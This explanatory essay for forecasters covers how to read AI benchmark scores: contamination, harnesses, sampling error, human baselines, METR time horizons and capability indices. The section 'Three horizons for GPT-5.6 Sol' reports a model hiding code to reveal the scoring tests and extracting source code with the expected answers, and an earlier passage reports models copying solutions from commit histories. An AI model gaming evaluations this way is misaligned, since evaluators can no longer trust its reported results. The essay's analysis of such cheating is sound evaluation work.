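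OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each task. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini once did so when given only the task's identification number. This is good evidence that all three had been trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, so a forecaster can't correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed amount.

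Models can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Testers can prevent this by removing the history, but they can't undo a model's training.

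Keeping a benchmark's tasks private makes its scores more reliable, if the tasks really are private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and normally scores models on the rest. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it. This matters when comparing OpenAI's models with other companies', although access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

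Another check is to compare scores on public and private tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, but its official score was 7.8%. Contamination or easier public games could produce such a gap, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with public test data did not saturate noticeably faster than private ones. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether contamination matters. Contamination can steepen a trend as well as raise its latest point, because an old benchmark has had more time to leak into the training data of newer models.

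### Which harness and budget produced the score?

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from it.

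| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% (about $26,000) | 98.6% (about $17,000) |
| high | 54.8% (about $41,000) | 99.9% (about $19,000) |
| low | 17.5% (about $38,000) | 98.0% (about $21,000) |
| none | 35.2% (about $50,000) | 96.7% (about $23,000) |

The effort setting changes the score greatly with one harness and hardly at all with the other. More effort doesn't always raise the score, since Astra did worse with low effort than with none on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score.

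Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage and later acknowledged the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, the gain was from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large jump, but the mismatch would badly distort an S-curve forecast. S-curves are fitted using the logarithm of the odds (the share solved divided by the share failed), and on that scale the mismatched comparison makes the gain about three times too large.

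Which score to start from depends on the forecast. The Provider Adapter score is probably closer to the truth for forecasts of what customers will be able to do with a company's product. The Standard harness score is better for trends across companies and years because the harness stays the same. ARC Prize now plans to report both.

The token budget belongs in the record too. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives a model up to a million tokens per problem, input and output combined, and makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A larger limit might raise the scores without any change in the models. On HLE, though, accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens only up to about 16,000 and then fell.

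### Did the tester give the model a fair chance?

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it a confusing prompt, no suitable tools or too little memory. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a baseline too low because it adds failures unrelated to ability and few successes to offset them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model could no longer see its early moves. OpenAI kept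 the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages.

A forecaster who recorded 13.3% in one month and 38.3% in the next would see the score nearly triple, even though both tests used the same model. Her forecast in the first month would also have started from too low a score, and so predicted too late a date for whatever she was forecasting.

OpenAI gains from a higher score and ran this test itself. But results for Astra from ARC Prize, which does not sell AI models, show an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model, so a forecaster can't apply OpenAI's factor of three to everyone else's scores.

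Developers know their own models best, which helps them avoid weak elicitation, but they also choose the settings and sometimes the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's score used 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489. Epoch AI's own tests use 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, and it expects these exclusions to have a negligible effect. A model that solves 350 of 477 tasks scores 73.4%. In the worst case, it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, and its score on the full 500 would be 70%, which is 3.4 points lower.

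Where possible, a forecaster should collect one score from the developer and one from an outside tester. If the scores differ by more than a few points, it is worth finding out why before using either.

### How many tasks are there?

A benchmark's problems are a sample of all the problems its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 43 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the usual formula for the standard error is:

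√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 0.076

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 percentage points, on either side of the score, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 65%. Two of the 43 problems are public, so Epoch AI usually bases its scores on the other 41, which makes the interval slightly wider.

If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the scores would need to be about 21 points apart for the difference to be clear. A forecaster with the results for each problem can detect a smaller difference, because both models attempted the same problems. Suppose one model solves six problems that the other misses, and the other solves none that the first misses. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen about 3% of the time, so this gap of only 14 points would be fairly convincing.

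The formula fails near 100%. For a model that solves 40 of 41 problems, it gives a range from 93% to an impossible 102%. For a model that solves all 41, it gives an error of zero, which would mean the model could never miss a similar problem. The Wilson interval avoids this by including only the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. It gives 87% to just under 100% for 40 correct answers, and 91% to 100% for 41.

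These intervals don't account for wrong answer keys, contamination, a poor harness or variation between attempts. Zhai and colleagues ran every model five times on each question and averaged the results, which reduces the variation between attempts but not the error from the choice of questions.

### How near is the ceiling?

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the sampling error of that gap, and find that 29 of their 60 benchmarks are saturated. The result depends on their unusual choice to replace the number of tasks with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't seem to separate models merely because of their size.

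Their index would give a 500-task benchmark 0.82 out of 1, which they label "high" saturation, if its top five models scored between 88% and 92%. With the real number of tasks, it would give 0.01, or "low". When they made that change across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% kept the same label, although the order hardly changed. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated.

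Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are tied but still below the ceiling. The distinction is hard to apply because the ceiling is usually unknown. If the best models are all stuck at 80%, they may share a weakness that the next generation will overcome, or the other 20% of tasks may be broken. A forecaster can find out which by reading some of the tasks that every model fails.

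### Fitting a curve too early

Forecasters often fit a logistic curve, the usual S-curve, to benchmark scores. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, and scores from before that point contain very little information about where it will flatten. In the table below, one curve levels off at 100% and the other at 70%, as might happen if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

| Half-years since first score | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
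|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 25% | 24% |
| 6 | 57% | 49% |
| 8 | 84% | 63% |

Over the first two years, the curves never differ by more than half a point. Even with 500 tasks, a score of 25% has a standard error of about two points, so no statistical method could identify which curve the models were on. Two years later, the curves are more than 20 points apart. Auditing the tasks would settle the question much sooner than waiting for more scores.

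Very low scores are also a poor guide to the growth rate. On a 41-problem set, a model that solves three problems instead of two has increased its odds of a correct answer by about half, but it might have guessed the third. HLE's organisers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Scores from the middle of the curve are the most informative, but models can pass through that range quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the time a forecaster has enough scores for a reliable fit, the benchmark may be close to its maximum score, and she probably needs to forecast performance on something harder.

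### Repairing a series of scores

When a benchmark contains wrong answers, the best repair is to rerun the old models on the corrected tasks. Epoch AI did this for a selection of notable models after correcting FrontierMath. On Zhai and colleagues' corrected HLE, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 7.1 points to 4.9. Rerunning models can't fix contamination or resolve the 689 HLE questions that remain unsettled, and it is impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn.

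When some old models are no longer available, a forecaster can use models that have scores on both versions to convert the rest. A straight line through the seven models in HLE-Verified's results table gives:

corrected score = 12.3 + 0.90 × original score

A model that scored 35% on the original would get about 44%. The line also gives 15% for a model that originally scored 3%, but the weakest of the seven models scored 20%, so there's no evidence that the line holds that far down. Seven models is also well short of the 23 or more that Costa calculated this kind of check needs. And if the two versions measure different abilities, no conversion will make their scores equivalent.

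When a model's score differs between two harnesses, a forecaster can run the forecast from each score. Astra's baseline on ARC-AGI-3 would then range from 62.7% to 99.9%. This range has no probability attached, and its ends aren't limits, since another harness could produce a score below 62.7%. Using both scores also helps more with the level than with the growth rate, because most models before Astra had only a Standard score, which leaves almost no earlier Provider Adapter scores from which to estimate a trend.

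## Checking human baselines and task times

Even with a corrected benchmark, forecasters need a human baseline to judge how close a model is to human performance, and the same benchmark can have more than one baseline.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, has two human baselines. The average tester scored 60%, but at least two people solved each task, so the testers as a group scored 100%. A model that scores 80% is therefore 20 points above the average tester and 20 points below the group.

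The same testers can produce both figures. If each person has a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle and three people try it, at least two of them will solve it 65% of the time. If nine people try it, at least two will solve it 99.6% of the time, so a group can score 100% even if none of its members does. A forecaster who wants to know when models will overtake a typical tester should use the 60%. The group result is better for checking the puzzles, because it shows that people can solve all of them.

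### Sample, tools, time and pay

A human baseline averaged over only a few testers is a rough estimate. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 points with ten testers and ±4 points with 100. Adding testers doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people, such as colleagues of the benchmark's makers.

Human baselines depend on the conditions under which people are tested. A tester without a search engine will do worse on factual questions than a model that can browse the web. A tester who gets a flat fee for attempting an eight-hour task has little reason to continue after the second hour. If she quits, her failure looks like a lack of ability and lowers the human baseline.

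People can also disagree with a benchmark's official answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 paid participants questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and social situations. On average, participants agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time. On questions about whether a statement was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 95% on those questions would be far above the human baseline, mainly because it had learned labels that most people reject.

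Some of the disagreement may arise because participants rated each answer on a sliding scale instead of choosing one. Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes. Capability forecasts usually need only the human-level comparison, and the questions used for it should have answers that people accept as correct.

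### Ordinary adults or experts

The Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. The people and the AI system would get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Evaluators would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each of ten areas, including memory, attention and social cognition.

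This baseline suits forecasts of when AI will match most adults across a wide range of abilities. Burnell and colleagues would look at each of the ten areas separately, so they would still find a significant weakness in a system that beats 99% of people at reasoning but only 30% at learning. Measuring the top of the scale requires a large sample, because with 100 people the 99th percentile depends on the best one or two and could change a lot with a different sample.

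A representative sample of adults is a poor baseline for skilled work. Most adults can't debug a database, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still be useless to a software company. Forecasts of when AI will take over some of a profession's work need a comparison with people in that profession, using their normal tools. Forecasts of misuse may need two comparison groups. If the concern is that AI could help an amateur do a virologist's work, the forecaster needs to know how well amateurs perform without AI and how well virologists perform.

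Expert baselines are ambiguous because "expert" can mean a graduate student or someone with 20 years of experience. Anyone who reports one should say how much experience the experts had.

### What reports leave out

In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite this review in *STREAM (ChemBio)* when they say it is common to claim that a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

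Research that uses people as judges has similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews three years of language-generation papers in which people rated text, and finds that researchers often left out important details, such as how they recruited the raters. Papers got credit for even minimal information, so the real gaps are probably larger. Rating text differs from taking a test, but readers need to know who the people were in both cases.

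STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. If evaluators used a human baseline, STREAM asks them to:

- describe the people and how the evaluators recruited them
- give statistics on their performance, and explain how their test differed from the AI's
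- describe how the evaluators elicited that performance, which would naturally include time limits and pay.

Evaluators who didn't use a human baseline should explain why it would have been inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. They can keep hazardous details out of the public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

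These items cover reporting only. An evaluator who tested three unmotivated students could meet all of them by disclosing this, but a forecaster would then at least know to ignore the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and all three left out a few.

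### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon relies on how long people take, not on how well they score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation works like this:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
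2. It runs the model on each task six times and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has two parameters: h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log2(t / h)))

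Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on its original tasks at roughly 0.6, so each doubling raises the odds of failure by a factor of about 1.8. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would have these chances:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
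| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

At 80% success, the odds of failure are one to four, so β × log2(t / h) must equal ln(0.25), or −1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.6, gives −2.31, so the task is 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The ratio depends heavily on the slope, β. If β were 0.25, the 80% horizon would be less than three minutes. When METR applied the method to other benchmarks, it excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25, because human time predicted success too weakly in those cases.

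A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Are the task times right?

METR's human baseline comes from expert testers. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and most went to universities ranked in the world's top 100. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the testers were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

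If METR's testers are faster than typical programmers, its estimates of task times are too low, and so are its estimates of the models' time horizons. If the testers are faster by the same factor on every task, the estimated growth rate is still right. Witkin's objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the literal figure of "five hours" than to doubt comparisons between models. If the bias changed with task length, those comparisons could be wrong too.

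Estimating task times from successful attempts alone probably introduces a bias that grows with task length. Suppose ten people try a task. Four finish, in two, three, four and five hours, and the other six give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.3 hours, but a typical tester needed more than eight. People presumably fail more often on long tasks, so this method would underestimate the times for those tasks the most and make the best models' time horizons too low.

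METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because its testers lack the background that someone already working on the project would have. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish in 30 minutes, so a model with a two-hour horizon could be matching only half an hour of her work. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has published enough data to say which is larger.

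*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that people also fail long tasks, so it is unfair to demand 50% success from a model at every length. It proposes finding the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people. However, METR has generally played down its data on human reliability because its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks.

The proposed measure is extremely sensitive to how well those testers perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from the measure's estimate for Claude, which is about 840,000 years. But if properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The horizon is the point where two similar curves cross, and that point can move a very long way when one of them shifts slightly. I wouldn't use this measure as a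 baseline until someone has paid people properly to do the long tasks.

For most long tasks, METR has only estimates of how long humans take. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 before, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%. METR also revised the human times for 26 existing tasks in the same update.

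Estimated task times could be fairly accurate, but they affect the results for the best models most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives guessed times as one reason not to take the figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

### When the long tasks run out

The small number of long tasks would be a problem even if every task time were exact. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. These aren't necessarily among the five long tasks with measured times. Six attempts at each task give 30 runs, but runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If a model's results split into thirds as GPT-5's did, its success rate on five tasks would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. If those tasks were the only evidence, an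 error of that size would change the horizon by a factor of 2.5 at the usual slope.

The shorter tasks help determine the curve only if the model fails some of them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its 95% interval runs from about five hours to 66. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and reports Claude Mythos Preview's result only as "at least 16 hours".

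With so little data at the top, choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. A 20% cut is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, but the error had mostly raised estimates, mainly for recent models, so it made growth look slightly too fast.

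Changing the tasks had moved some models much further. When METR introduced the 228-task suite, it re-estimated models it had already tested:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

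METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to the new testing software. The new figures generally fall within the old intervals. But a forecaster who takes GPT-4's figure from the old column and GPT-5's from the new one gets 25-fold growth, while taking both from the new column gives 59-fold growth.

The same proportional increase in task length may not always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of this flat range lies between GPT-4's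 time horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of 60, so the growth from one to the other may exaggerate how much models improved.

Fithian's curve fits held-out results better than METR's straight-line assumption. The horizon is still meaningful, since difficulty follows human time fairly closely outside the flat region, but a forecaster should look at the plot of success against task length as well as the horizon METR reads from it.

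### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

Depending on how METR scored those runs, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours.

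Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and passes by cheating in the other 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon if β is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 5 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 11 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | 21 hours |

The horizon changes by a factor of about four, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. A flatter curve would widen the range; if β were 0.25, it would run from under three hours to 84 hours. The real range for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least a factor of 24.

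None of the rules is clearly right. Counting runs where the model cheated as failures is reasonable if a forecaster wants to know how often the model will do the job as instructed, but it underestimates ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving those runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, but it may well cheat most on tasks it can't solve. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

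METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's capability. It also thinks its prompts may affect how often models cheat, so the same model could get a different horizon with different instructions. A forecaster who needs a value for GPT-5.6 Sol should record all three with their scoring rules or leave the model out of the trend, rather than default to the middle figure.

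### Longer and less tidy tasks

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR published an update of its time horizon work in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds appendices on how METR estimates difficulty and collects human baselines. The new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

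This partly answers another of Witkin's objections, which METR had already acknowledged, that the tasks were unrealistic. The old tasks were all scored automatically and didn't involve working with anyone else, and mistakes rarely had lasting consequences. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some of METR's measures continued to improve exponentially despite these results, so progress on coding may not carry over to work that depends on judgement.

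Adding longer tasks lets a benchmark measure longer time horizons, but human times for those tasks are harder to collect. Getting three completed times for a 100-hour task takes at least 300 paid hours, and more if anyone gives up. Many of the times for the longest tasks will probably still be estimates, so a forecaster should check how many before using a new time horizon.

Records of real work provide a rough comparison for METR's results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Putting these two results into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that Mythos Preview reached on METR's tasks.

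The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the task lengths and used different models and a different measure of success. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. For forecasting when agents will take over research at a company like OpenAI, its task records are a better starting point than a horizon on METR's suite, as long as OpenAI keeps estimating the times in the same way.

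## Combining benchmarks into one capability index

No single benchmark can measure differences across the whole range of models. OpenAI's first two GPT models would score 0% on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a forecaster who wants a longer series has to combine several.

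In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues proposed a way to combine benchmarks into one capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses their approach and adds new models and scores as they appear.

### From scores to abilities

Each AI model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

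A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

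A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a rising trend in the results isn't built in. The method comes from educational testing, which uses it to compare students who took different exams.

Benchmark scores don't determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore has to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number is about 15% higher, but this doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, because different anchors would give a different percentage. The choice of anchors doesn't affect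 comparisons between gaps, such as whether one gain is twice as large as another.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two tests. If model A took only the old test and model C took only the new one, they can be compared through model B, which took both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
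| C | – | 50% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, set both slopes to 1 and the old test's difficulty to 0.

1. A scored 50% on the old test, so its ability is 0.
2. B's odds of success on the old test are 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so B's ability is 2.
3. B scored 12% on the new test, which puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 4.
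4. C scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is 4.

A and C have no test in common, but B's results put C four units above A.

Now suppose B's 12% was wrong because the harness kept deleting its notes, and a proper run gives 27%. B is then only 1 unit below the new test's difficulty, so the estimated difficulty falls to 3. C's estimated ability also falls to 3, even though C's own score was correct, while the estimates for A and B stay the same. If the models came out a year apart, the original estimates showed steady growth of 2 units a year, but the corrected ones show growth halving to 1 unit in the second year.

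An error in B's old score would change the estimated abilities of both B and C. If the 88% should have been 73%, B's ability would fall from 2 to 1, and C's would again fall from 4 to 3.

With three linking models instead of one, the same error in one of them would move C by about a third as much. The real index has many such links, but fitting it also means estimating the slopes, which takes more data.

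### Missing scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the 6,802 that a complete table would hold. Gaps do little harm if they are unrelated to how well the models would have done, but they may be related, because developers choose which results to publish.

Suppose a model is tested on eight benchmarks, and the abilities implied by its scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of five points. If the developer publishes only the best four results, the average implied ability will be about 3.6 points too high, which is nearly three months of progress at 15 points a year.

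Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its *FAQ* and reduces it by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good for the developer. It also requires at least four usable scores for each model. However, when Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model from different test settings, they kept the highest, which raises the estimates.

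They also tested whether models appear more capable on the benchmarks that developers report. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine that at least one major developer had reported with ten that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so this one could easily be due to chance. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could also miss a real effect of moderate size.

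### Related tests and thin links

The index treats each benchmark as separate evidence, but several test similar skills. If four scores each have an independent error of six points, their average has an error of three. If the errors all move together, perhaps because a model was trained unusually heavily on mathematics, the average still has an error of six. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.

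A single number also hides differences between developers' models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore tend to raise Claude's position, even if no model had changed.

The newest tests are often only weakly linked to the others because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think this makes them somewhat overestimate how difficult the hardest benchmarks are. Index scores are also less certain the further they are from those of the two anchor models, which are fixed by definition and so have no error range. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores very close to the anchor GPT-5. It is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, and 9.3 points wide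 for GPT-4, which scores 126.2.

The regular index leaves out models released before 2023 because they have few scores. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* called this a mistake and argued that extending the series back through older, saturated tests would show whether the method still works when today's tests saturate too. When Ho and colleagues included the earlier models, they found average growth of 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55.

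### When old values change

Epoch AI refits everything whenever it adds data, so a model's value can change although its own scores have not.

| Edition | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 140.7 | 144.3 | 150 |
| December 2025 | 142.3 | 146.8 | 150 |
| September 2026 | 142.7 | 147.1 | 150 |

The move from 142.3 to 142.7 is trivial, but earlier changes were large enough to matter. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 has halved, from 5.7 points to 2.9. The first edition fixed GPT-5's medium reasoning setting at 150, while the December edition fixed its high setting at 150. This explains some of the change, but only about 0.2 of the 1.6 points that o1 gained between the two editions.

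A forecaster who took o1's score from the first edition and o3's from the latest would calculate a gain of 6.4 points, but within any one edition the gain is between 3.6 and 4.5. Both scores should come from the same edition, just as METR's old and new results should be compared within the same task suite.

Versions of the index can also include different models. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used the company's own version, and METR's figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card mainly because it covered newer, unreleased models.

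### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an 85% increase.

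The two lines fit better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, two lines fit better in 80–90% of the samples, depending on the penalty. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up factor is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

In one of the 17 records, Epoch AI apparently paired a later version's score with an earlier version's date. The table puts Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, but other editions give the May version about 127 and the September version about 132.5. With the September date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro in the list of records. The same method then puts the break in mid-May and the speed-up at about 2.0, so the error had made the acceleration look slightly smaller.

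The trend before the break poses a harder problem. A line through the five record-setting models from DeepMind's Gopher, in December 2021, to GPT-4, in March 2023, rises by about 15 points a year, about the same as the trend since April 2024. In the 13 months after GPT-4, the record rose by only 1.5 points. The earlier slope of 8.3 therefore averages fast growth and a near standstill, and progress could equally have paused after GPT-4 and then resumed its old pace. The early values are too uncertain to settle this, since GPT-4's interval in that edition runs from 115 to 133. But a series that starts with GPT-4 begins with the pause, which makes almost any later growth look like an acceleration.

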